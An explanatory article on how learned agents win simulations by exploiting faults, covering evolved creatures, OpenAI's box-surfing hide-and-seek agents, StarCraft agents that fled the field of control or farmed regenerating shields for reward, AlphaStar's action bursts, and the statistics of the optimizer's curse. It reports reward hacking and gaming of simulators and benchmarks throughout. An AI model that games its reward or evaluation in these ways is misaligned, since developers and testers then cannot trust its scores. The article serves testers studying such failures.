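# How reinforcement-learning opponents exploit errors in simulators, and how testers tell

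## Why a learned opponent finds a simulator's errors

A learned opponent is an adversary whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Developers train such opponents in computer simulations, where they sometimes win by exploiting a fault in the simulation. Known cases include hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes and simulated fighter aircraft that won with head-on gun attacks. Such a win is little evidence of what would work in the real world, and it can be hard to tell that it depended on a fault.

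A simulator is a program that models a world and the agents acting in it. An agent is anything that chooses actions in that world, whether a person at a control stick or another program. The simulator stores the current state of the world, such as positions, speeds, fuel and who has detected whom. It takes in each agent's action, applies its rules and computes the state a fraction of a second later, and it repeats this thousands of times per fight.

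Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an opponent in a simulated world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agent learning by repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In an air fight, the reward might be +1 for shooting the other aircraft down and −1 for being shot down. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps observations to actions, to raise the expected total reward, J = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Only rewards enter this total, so a manoeuvre that no pilot would attempt counts for as much as a textbook one if it earns the same reward.

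In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents get harder to beat as it improves. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, describes the process in *AI Finds A Way* as millions of tiny discoveries stacked on one another. Over 40 days of training, a successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for its own. Discoveries about simulator errors build up in the same way. Once one copy gains an advantage from an error, the others must learn to counter it or lose, so their strategies come to depend on the error too.

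Armed forces and their suppliers have reason to want learned opponents, because scripted and human ones have limits. A scripted adversary repeats itself, so trainees and automatic systems can learn to beat the script without getting better at fighting. Skilled human adversaries are scarce and cannot fight ten thousand engagements overnight. A learned opponent can, and it may find a weakness in the system under test that the designers never thought to look for. This helps only if the weakness is real. If the opponent won through a fault in the simulator, engineers may spend months defending against an attack that no enemy could make, while the true weaknesses go unexamined.

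### Fidelity depends on the purpose

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches the real thing for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because every simulator leaves something out. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) attribute the mismatch to omitted physical effects, poor estimates of parameters such as friction, and the division of continuous time into steps. They also report that Collins and colleagues compared five physics engines with a real robot in 2019, using motion capture. The engines reproduced the robot's own controlled movement accurately but did worse when it interacted dynamically with objects. The same engine can therefore have high fidelity for planning a movement but low fidelity for simulating a collision.

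A flight simulator for human trainees can have many errors that go unnoticed. Trainees fly roughly as their instructors taught them, they have habits and fears from real aircraft, and they cannot reverse a control sixty times a second. The simulator can be badly wrong in situations they never reach without harming the training. A learning agent goes through billions of situations, including those, and it does not avoid a maneuver because it seems implausible.

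Two cases from the 1990s show what a learned opponent can find in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes both. They involve evolutionary algorithms, an older relative of reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs, alters the copies at random and keeps those that score best on a "fitness function", which corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning.

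In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. When he selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which sent them through the water at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used Euler's method, which computes each new position as if speeds and forces stayed constant during the time step. The resulting error is negligible for ordinary motion, but in fast motion it accumulates and can add energy. In the simplest version of the method, a part that swings like a frictionless spring gains energy by a factor of 1 + ω²h² at every step, where ω is its frequency in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that swings once every six seconds gains about 1% per second, while one that swings three times a second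 multiplies its energy about 33-fold per second. The twitching creatures survived selection because they were fast. When Sims selected for jumping, he met a different fault. Creatures that knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the controller varies the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. The evolved controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, and the values rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore registered no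 stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to controllers that would have applied a catastrophic load in reality.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often such cases occur, but there is a mathematical reason to expect them.

### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose a developer compares n tactics. Tactic i has a true value μᵢ, the score it would earn in reality, and a simulated score Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the simulator's error. Assume for now that the errors average zero, so that the simulator doesn't overrate or underrate any tactic on average. The developer picks the tactic with the highest simulated score.

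That score will be too high on average, and the proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes only a few steps. Let b be the tactic that is truly best. The highest simulated score is at least as high as b's simulated score, simply because it is the highest. On average b's simulated score equals its true value. Therefore

E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ.

The chosen tactic's true value cannot exceed b, so its simulated score overstates that value on average, even though each individual estimate was unbiased. Choosing a tactic for its high score creates the bias, because a high score reflects both merit and lucky error.

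Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing for people who analyse business decisions. Robotics has its own version. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the "simulation optimization bias" for a developer who does not know the real masses, frictions and delays and therefore trains on n simulators with randomly drawn values. Write Ĵₙ(θ) for the average return of policy θ on those n simulators, and J(θ) for its average over every simulator that the developer could have drawn. The bias is

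b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ),

with both maxima taken over all policies. In words, it is the expected score of the best policy on the sample, minus the score of the best policy there is. It is never negative, and it shrinks on average as n grows. Muratore and colleagues take the idea from a 1989 proof by Hobbs and Hepenstal about optimisation in water planning, not from Smith and Winkler, but the logic is the same. Smith and Winkler's "disappointment" compares the winner's score with the winner's own true value, so it equals the simulation optimization bias plus whatever the developer loses by picking the wrong tactic. When all the tactics are equally good there is nothing to lose, and the two quantities coincide.

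For example, suppose every tactic truly wins 50% of its fights, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of four percentage points. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n such draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. This is 1.54 for 10 tactics and 3.24 for 1,000. The last row below uses a value from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online survey of such methods.

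| Tactics compared | Expected overstatement (standard deviations) | Apparent win rate of the best-looking tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 53% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 76% |

With a thousand tactics the developer sees an opponent that wins 63% of its fights and has in fact found nothing.

Real differences between tactics weaken the effect. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and only 0.07 when they are three apart, because the best option is then nearly always chosen. Errors shared by all tactics also matter less. If a simulator adds ten points to every tactic's score, their ranking doesn't change.

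In another respect, the example understates the problem. When errors are normally distributed, the overstatement grows very slowly, and searching ten billion tactics instead of a thousand only doubles it. But errors like those Sims and Feldt ran into are close to zero almost everywhere and huge in a few places. If one tactic in a million triggers such a fault, someone who tries ten tactics at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering it, while a search through a billion will trigger it about a thousand times. Reinforcement learning moves towards tactics that have earned some reward instead of searching at random, so a fault that gives a small advantage when partly triggered can lead the agent to trigger it fully.

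The assumption that errors average zero is also doubtful. A bug in the collision code gives the same wrong answer on every run, so ten thousand repetitions only measure the wrong answer more precisely. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied this kind of systematic error in the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built artificial data in which no assignment could do better than a random one, then followed a common procedure. They fitted a model to past outcomes, used it to choose assignments, and used a model again to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%, all of it spurious. They also show that the problem can remain even when the model is accurate and stable on past data and the analyst uses separate data for choosing assignments and for judging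 them. The model's errors were small for the decisions people had made before, but large for the new decisions that the optimiser preferred. Similarly, a combat simulator that engineers have checked against recordings of ordinary flights can have large errors in the manoeuvres that a learned opponent prefers.

Experiments on hardware are consistent with this. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers for two laboratory machines, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Controllers trained on a single simulated model solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but 2 trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. The researchers suspect a wrong friction value in one case and a worn plastic gear in the other, which probably explain part of the failure. A policy can depend on an error without gaining anything spectacular from it. The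 researchers acknowledge that their estimate of the bias assumes the real world resembles one of the simulators that the developer might have drawn. If all of those simulators contain the same faulty line of code, the estimate cannot detect it.

### Where the errors sit

An artifact is behaviour of the simulated world that comes from how the simulator was built and has no counterpart in reality. Sorting artifacts by the part of the simulator that produces them is useful because that is the part somebody will have to repair.

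Motion physics covers how things move when nothing touches them and how forces add up. This category includes Sims's twitching swimmers and Feldt's overflow. The overflow came from the way computers store numbers, but it belongs here because the quantity that came out wrong was a force.

Contact and collision produce a separate class of errors. A simulator advances in steps, so two solid objects can overlap before it detects the collision. The contact model, the part of the physics engine that handles touching, must then push them apart, and the push can add energy that the objects should not have. In a simulator for soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues used, the program took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computing time. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. With the longer steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected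 the overlap and pushed them back up, and the resulting vibration moved the creatures quickly across the floor. The developers of the video game *NERO* were also surprised when their simulated robots learned to wiggle straight up vertical walls, which was possible because of a little-known bug in a commercial game engine.

Errors of sensing and information give an agent knowledge it would not have in reality, such as the exact position of an aircraft that its radar could not see. A less obvious example comes from Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted simulated creatures to learn which foods were poisonous. They evolved networks that scored well while ignoring nearly all of their sensory input. The experiment had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so the networks needed only to reverse whatever had happened last.

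The weapons model matters in a military simulator because it determines who wins. Instead of tracking each bullet or missile, many simulators use a weapons engagement zone, a region around an aircraft in which a target counts as hit or open to attack. If the zone has the wrong shape or ignores how hard it is to aim, any policy that can reach it gets undeserved wins.

The last class of errors is in the software around the simulated world, which runs the match, stores the data and declares the winner. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved neural network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their internal maps of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The rules of the game were correct,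 and a tester who watched only the win rate would have mistaken the network for a strong player.

### Simulator error and reward error

Sims's creatures also exploited a flaw in the reward. To get them to walk, he rewarded average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. The simulator was right, since a real tower would fall too, but the reward measured speed when Sims wanted walking.

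Lehman and colleagues classify these two faults separately as "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", and Dharna and colleagues draw a similar line between gaming a training signal and breaking the constraints of an environment. A tester can tell the faults apart by imagining a perfect simulator with the same reward, in which the falling towers would still score well but the twitching swimmers would not. Better physics would not have stopped the towers, which Sims dealt with by letting each creature settle before scoring began. He had to repair the simulation to deal with the swimmers.

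Simulator errors and reward errors are hard to separate when the simulator computes the reward. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. The score was incomplete because the physics was incomplete. Air-combat simulators are similar because an engagement zone models a weapon and is also used to award points.

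### Exploit or insight

For testers, an exploit is a way of winning that depends on a simulator artifact and would fail, or work much less well, without it. A tactical insight is an unexpected way of winning that still works when the relevant part of the simulator is made realistic. The two look identical during training because both raise the reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the pathologies.

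Surprise is a poor guide to whether a learned opponent has found a good tactic or a simulator error. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone where players learn from childhood not to place one. Some spectators thought the operator had made a mistake. The move, now famous as Move 37, helped to win the game, and professionals have since changed how they play. Nobody had to wonder whether it exploited a simulator error, because the rules define Go completely and a program can reproduce them exactly. Simulated dogfights are different. When a learned opponent wins one with a manoeuvre that pilots never use, pilots may avoid it because it doesn't work in real flight, or because their training never let them find out that it does.

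## Hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes

The best-known learned opponents to exploit a simulator played hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), of the AI company OpenAI, describe them in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. An autocurriculum is the series of increasingly hard tasks that competing agents create for one another as they improve. The team wanted to know whether competition alone could lead agents to use tools, with no reward for doing so. Errors in the simulator did no damage because the team was not modelling a real place, and the game is simple enough to trace most of the exploits to a cause.

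### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with boxes, ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent moves by applying a horizontal force to its own body and by turning. It can grab a nearby box or ramp, which then moves with it, or lock one in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees only what is in its line of sight and within a cone in front of it, but it also has a distance sensor. MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, computes how everything moves.

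A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96 steps (40%), the hiders prepare while the seekers cannot move, and neither team earns any reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A team's total therefore lies between −144 and +144, apart from a penalty of 10 for an agent that strays outside an 18-metre square. Neither team earns anything for touching a box, building a shelter or climbing a ramp.

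### Six stages

Both teams began with random movements and trained by self-play. New behaviour appeared in this order:

| Games played so far | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build shelters out of boxes and walls, and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp up to the shelter and climb in |
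| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers can move |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, whose reporter interviewed two of the researchers. The first four stages, which would make sense in a real yard, did not surprise the team. According to the World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), two hiders often had too little time to fetch the ramps together and still build a shelter, so they divided the work, with one building while the other dealt with the ramps.

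After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the researchers suspected that the agents had no new strategies left to find. The seekers began to ride on boxes, which the team called "box surfing", after another 270 million games. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, reports that the whole run took five days and nearly 500 million games, with about 4,000 in progress at once. If the games ran at a steady pace, a tester who stopped after two days would have seen sensible opponents and no surfing.

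Batch size, the amount of experience used for each policy update, also mattered. OpenAI reports in its post about the work that agents trained with smaller batches never learned to lock the ramps in the games allotted to them. A short or small training run that finds no exploit is therefore weak evidence that the simulator has none.

### How surfing works

By the fifth stage, the ramps were locked at the edge of the arena. Seekers could not move or unlock them but could still climb them, and the boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp. A seeker would drag an unlocked box to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp and step onto the box. It would then grab the box under it and push itself towards the hiders' shelter. The box moved with the seeker on top, high enough to see over the walls and drop in.

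Everything before the last push is ordinary physics. A person walks by pushing backwards on the ground, which pushes the person forwards. The simulated agents have no legs, so they apply a force directly to their own bodies, which produces much the same motion on the floor. But as Baker and colleagues explain, an agent can apply this force whether or not it is touching the ground, so it can push itself just as well from the top of a box.

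When an agent grabs a box, the simulator rigidly links the two in their current relative position. An agent can grab a box it is standing on, because the box is within reach and the grabbing code does not check whether the agent is on top of it.

Let F be the force that the agent applies to itself, f the friction between the box and the floor, and mₐ and m_b the masses of agent and box. Once the box is sliding, the linked pair accelerates at

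a = (F − f) / (mₐ + m_b).

A real person on a crate has no such force F. When the person pulls on the crate, the crate pulls back on the person equally, and the two forces cancel. The only outside horizontal force is friction with the floor, which at best lets the person jerk the crate along in small hops. In the simulator, F has no equal and opposite force to cancel it, so the box glides across the arena whenever F is larger than the friction.

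### A movement rule and a contact fault

MuJoCo correctly computed how the box would move under the force it was given. OpenAI calls the environment a "high fidelity physics simulator", which is fair for boxes that agents push across a floor. The error was in how the team had designed agents' movement on top of the engine. A fix would change that design, for example by letting agents push themselves only while they touch the floor.

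The hiders learned a different kind of exploit. They pushed ramps into a corner of the arena at just the right angle until the ramps passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Nothing in the movement rules allowed this, and the contact model should have stopped the ramps. A likely cause is that the ramp and the wall overlapped between two time steps and the engine then pushed the ramp out on the far side.

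Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case in their August 2026 collection, call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, although the original team, whom they quote, attributed it to how the agents move. The difference affects how to fix it, because a more accurate physics engine would keep the ramps inside the arena but would not prevent surfing.

Seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which Packt Hub, a news site for programmers, lists among the surprises the team reported. This behaviour is harder to classify as an exploit, because a real ramp also throws a fast runner into the air. An agent that reaches the ramp at speed v and then coasts can rise by at most v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 1.3 metres at 5 metres per second. A much higher jump would suggest that the contact model had added energy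 or that the agent had kept pushing itself in mid-air.

### Running away for ever

The earliest exploit appeared in the first versions of the arena, which Dharna and colleagues report had no boundary. Hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall, then backed away from the seekers forever while holding the wall between them. The seekers never saw them, so the hiders always won. Packt Hub describes the same trick with a box and says it was rare. Both accounts can be true if few hiders found the trick and those that did always won.

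Better physics would not have prevented this, because a person with a head start and a light enough shield could do the same on a real, endless plain. The game lacked a rule that hiders must stay in the area. The researchers added walls around the arena and, probably as a backup, the penalty for leaving it. Because the fix changed both the environment and the reward, Dharna and colleagues remark that they could have classified the case as a faulty reward instead of a faulty environment.

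With the boundary in place, training produced the shelters, the ramps and the rest of the sequence that the team had hoped for. It also produced new exploits, and the boundary probably encouraged one of them, in which hiders pushed ramps out through the outer walls. The penalty for leaving the arena applied to agents but not to objects, so the hiders weren't penalised for this. Removing a ramp was also a stronger defence than locking it, because a seeker can climb a locked ramp and start surfing from it, but no one can use a ramp outside the arena.

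The researchers describe a fix for only one of these exploits, the endless run. They left surfing in, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking the boxes. Baker and colleagues suggest future research on building environments without such unwanted behaviour.

### What the researchers measured

Because nobody can watch 500 million games, Baker and colleagues followed the stages by recording how far boxes and ramps moved, both during the preparation phase and afterwards, and how many were locked. These measurements reflect the hiders' strategies well. When hiders learn to build shelters, they move and lock many more boxes during preparation, and when they learn to defend against ramps, they do the same with ramps.

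Surfing is harder to detect from such numbers, because a seeker can move a box the same distance by dragging it across the floor or by riding it. OpenAI acknowledges that object movement is also an ambiguous measure because the total distance does not show direction. To recognise surfing, someone has to watch the game or record how high the seeker is when it moves the box.

The reward curve was even less helpful. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the curve shows only the balance between them. If seekers have a hider in view on 72 of the 144 scored steps, both teams score zero, whether the seekers got there by chasing, climbing or surfing. If the curve moves in the seekers' favour, they may have found a new trick or become better at an old one. If it stays flat, both teams may have stopped learning or may be improving at the same rate. Baker and colleagues warn in a footnote that the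 reward does not track the appearance of new skills.

Ratings such as Elo, which chess organisations use to rank players by their results against one another, partly solve this problem. Testers can use them to show that today's seekers beat last week's. But OpenAI points out that ratings don't show whether the improvement came from a new adaptation or from practice at an old one. Testers also can't use a seeker's rating to distinguish surfing from legitimate skill, because both would raise it.

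The team's fourth measurement was a set of five new tasks. Three tested cognition and memory: keeping count of objects that had moved out of sight, returning to the starting point after locking a box, and locking boxes in an order the agent had to discover. The other two tested how well the agents handled objects: moving boxes to marked positions and building a shelter around a cylinder. The researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with two other groups, one that started from scratch and one that had first practised "count-based exploration", in which agents earn reward for reaching situations they have rarely encountered.

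The hide-and-seek agents did modestly better on three of the five tasks. On shelter building they learned slightly more slowly than the comparison agents, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI suspects their skills were so closely tied to the original game that further training could not easily separate them from it.

These tasks measured whether skills carry over to new goals, but not whether the skills were realistic, because all five ran in the same kind of simulated world, with the same shortcut for movement. An agent could have done well on all five and still surfed on boxes. A transfer test for realism would run the trained policy, unchanged, in a different simulator or on real robots.

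### A strategy and a flaw

From the start, OpenAI described box surfing both as a strategy and as an exploit of the simulator. Its post presents six strategies, some of which, OpenAI admits, "we did not know our environment supported". Later in the post, in a passage on surprising behaviours, OpenAI warns that agents often exploit an environment or a physics engine in ways its builders did not intend, and gives surfing as an example. Its Twitter announcement, reproduced by The Sociable, said the agents ultimately used tools "to break our simulated physics".

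Baker and colleagues present surfing as the fifth stage in their results, but in the discussion they also treat it as an exploit. They write that agents are skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of an environment, and give as examples surfing without touching the ground and running away behind boxes. They mention inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately, which fits the distinction between a movement rule and a contact fault.

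Journalists tended to describe surfing as either innovation or exploitation. Quanta Magazine treated it as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, and quoted Baker as finding it exciting. A TechCrunch article republished by the World Economic Forum called it the exploitation of an unintended feature of the game world. Baker told IEEE Spectrum that such surprises could be a safety problem in more complex environments, but that they also offer hope that AI will solve problems in ways people had not thought of, according to Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*.

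The experiment tested whether competition would keep producing complicated behaviour that nobody had rewarded. For that purpose, surfing on boxes is as good a result as climbing a ramp, and arguably better, since it took more steps and a longer search. The laws of the agents' world were whatever the simulator computed, and the seekers discovered that those laws let them ride on boxes.

Surfing is an exploit if the tester wants to know what a real opponent could do, because it only works when an agent can push itself along without touching the ground. Other parts of the plan would still work without that ability, such as using a ramp that the other side has locked but left standing, and a tester who dismissed the whole sequence as a glitch would miss that idea. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work of this kind fits agents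 to one particular niche or gives them a general ability to deal with situations they have never met. The seekers' surfing is an example of fitting a niche, since it depends on how movement works in this simulator.

The simulator error also shaped the behaviour of the hiders, who never surfed. Locking every box before building is sensible in the simulated arena. In a real one, hiders who did it because of surfing would spend part of a short preparation time guarding against an attack that could not happen. This habit is also harder to recognise as a product of the error, because a hider locking up its boxes merely seems cautious, while a seeker gliding across the floor on a box is obviously exploiting a fault in the simulator. If the developers had been training the hiders for use and the seekers only as opponents to make them more robust, the finished system would have kept this habit.

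## StarCraft agents that left the battlefield or acted faster than people can

The hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator's physics, but learned opponents can also win through other kinds of faults. Two examples from around 2019 come from StarCraft II, a commercial war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In one, agents won by getting another program to fight for them. In the other, a program called AlphaStar beat professional players, but it saw more of the map than they could and acted faster in the decisive fights.

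### Leaving the field of control

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents 14 small battles for testing teams of learning agents. The battles leave out the game's economy. Each soldier, or "unit", on the learning team has its own agent, which sees only what is near it. The game's built-in AI, a hand-written script, controls the enemy army. The agents win if they kill every enemy unit before time runs out.

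The benchmark, SMAC, has two rewards. The sparse reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gives points for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning, so agents can learn even from battles they lose.

Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without the shaped reward. The rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the "field of control", the region in which the training software gave them their orders. There, the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought the battle.

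This could look like progress. Untrained agents lose nearly every battle, so their average reward is close to −1. If the same script commands two equal armies, each should win about half the time, for an average near 0. Running off the field takes a few moves in one direction, while winning takes aim, timing and coordination between several agents. Foerster gives no figures, so the size of the rise in reward is unknown.

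The benchmark's standard measure of success, like the reward, would credit the agents with a battle that the built-in AI won for them. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps, play 32 test battles and record the share that the agents' side wins. Tracking the agents' movements might not have exposed the problem either. In one scenario, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. The Stalkers can win only by "kiting", which means retreating so that the enemy chases them around the map, and shooting as they go. On a graph of distance from the enemy, agents that kite could look much like agents that are leaving. Testers could tell the two apart by watching a replay or logging which program issued each order.

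The team changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues point out that the case would count as a reward error if the team had instead penalised the agents for leaving. In the ordinary game, an idle unit under attack fights back without an order. For the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues also switched this reflex off for the agents' units, but left it on for the enemy's, because they wanted the agents to discover tactics themselves. With the reflex on, agents could have collected some reward by standing still.

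A military simulator can have similar fallbacks, such as an autopilot that flies an aircraft when its controlling program stops responding, or a script that takes over units outside the exercise area. If the fallback fights better than a half-trained policy, training will favour actions that trigger it.

### Shields that grow back

Agents in the same benchmark found another trick, which exploited only an error in the reward. Some enemy units are Protoss, an alien race whose shields recover if they aren't hit for a while. The shaped reward counted damage to shields as well as to health. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for their shields to recover and shoot the shields down again.

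*Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) lists the benchmark's rewards as one point for each point of damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for winning the battle. Removing a 50-point shield four times therefore earns as much as winning. An agent would score highest by keeping the enemy alive for as long as possible to collect damage points, then winning just before time runs out.

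Shields recover under StarCraft's normal rules, so a perfect copy of the game would have rewarded this behaviour too. The sparse reward removes the incentive because it gives no points for damage, but changing the reward did not fix the flaw in the control software. The agents that ran off the battlefield were training without the shaped reward, and according to Dharna and colleagues they did so after the team had patched the shield exploit.

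### What later benchmarks changed

By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly all of SMAC's battles. *SMACv2* (2022) traced part of this success to a weakness in the benchmark. A policy given only the elapsed time could still win a fair share of the games in many scenarios, because the battles varied so little that agents could rely on a memorised series of orders. The new benchmark generates new scenarios for each battle, so memorised orders no longer work.

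*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) requires agents to complete tasks with several stages and use their surroundings, without a precise reward to guide them at each step.

Neither change would have prevented the boundary exploit, because agents can run off the field wherever they start and whatever the reward for winning. Updates to the game can also affect a policy's score. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the page from which researchers download the benchmark, warns that results from different versions of StarCraft II are not always comparable.

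### AlphaStar's view of the map

AlphaStar, from the AI company DeepMind, played the whole game, including the economy. It first learned to imitate human players and then trained against a league of other agents. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each, though TLO was not playing the race he specialises in.

Human players see one part of the map at a time through a movable camera, alongside a small overview, so they can miss one fight while watching another. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program instead received a list of all visible units and their properties, wherever they were on the map. The list left out enemy units that none of its own units could see, so the program did not have perfect information, but it never had to spend time or actions on looking around. It also gave its orders as coordinates and unit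 numbers, so it could not misclick.

### Why the speed limits allowed bursts

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in an online question session that the team had capped AlphaStar at 600 actions per minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. The software ignored actions above these limits.

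The caps allowed 50 actions in 5 seconds, 100 in 15, 160 in 30 and 300 in 60. An agent could therefore act at the maximum rate of 600 actions per minute for ten seconds if it did nothing in the five seconds before and the five seconds after. Fights in StarCraft are often short and decisive, so an agent gains a lot by saving its actions for them.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in the matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

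Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's busiest five seconds ran at 495 actions per minute. MaNa's ran at 615, but MaNa reached that peak early in the game by flicking between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game, and most of its actions there needed precise timing.

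Korzekwa then compared peak action rates from the five MaNa games with those from 15 games between human professionals. In combat, the humans mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he was not confident that any exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and its lowest peak in a game it won against MaNa was just under 500. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he notes that combat orders are hard to separate from other actions in a replay.

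Critics also objected to AlphaStar's view of the map. In the online discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, one participant argued that AlphaStar had directed three fights at once in a way no one using a camera could. Another suggested playing StarCraft at a tenth of its normal speed, like slow chess, so people would have time to choose each action separately.

### The match with a camera

DeepMind trained two new agents, one with the full view and one that had to move a camera, and found them almost equally strong on its internal leaderboard. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its click rate, reactions or view. The comparison supports the claim about the view, at least in games against other agents. DeepMind did not vary the agents' speed, so the comparison cannot rule out speed as the reason for the wins.

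On 24 January 2019, MaNa played a live game against a prototype with the camera restriction and won. The restriction may have contributed, but the prototype had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and MaNa now had five games' experience of how AlphaStar played. Korzekwa considers three explanations: trouble with the camera, too little training, and flaws that had been there all along and that MaNa had now learned to exploit. He favours the first two, partly because the prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, but a single game is too little evidence to settle the question.

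### The version published in Nature

The team tightened the limits for its next version in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the new conditions and results.

| | Matches of December 2018 | Version in Nature |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units on the map | Camera view, with less detail about enemies outside it |
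| Most actions in 5 seconds | 50 | 22, not counting duplicates |
| Delay | About 350 ms on average | About 110 ms to process and act, plus an average wait of 370 ms between observations |
| Scope | One race, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players on the public ranking system |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

The agent played anonymously and reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league. TLO, by then a co-author of the paper, wrote that the agent's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

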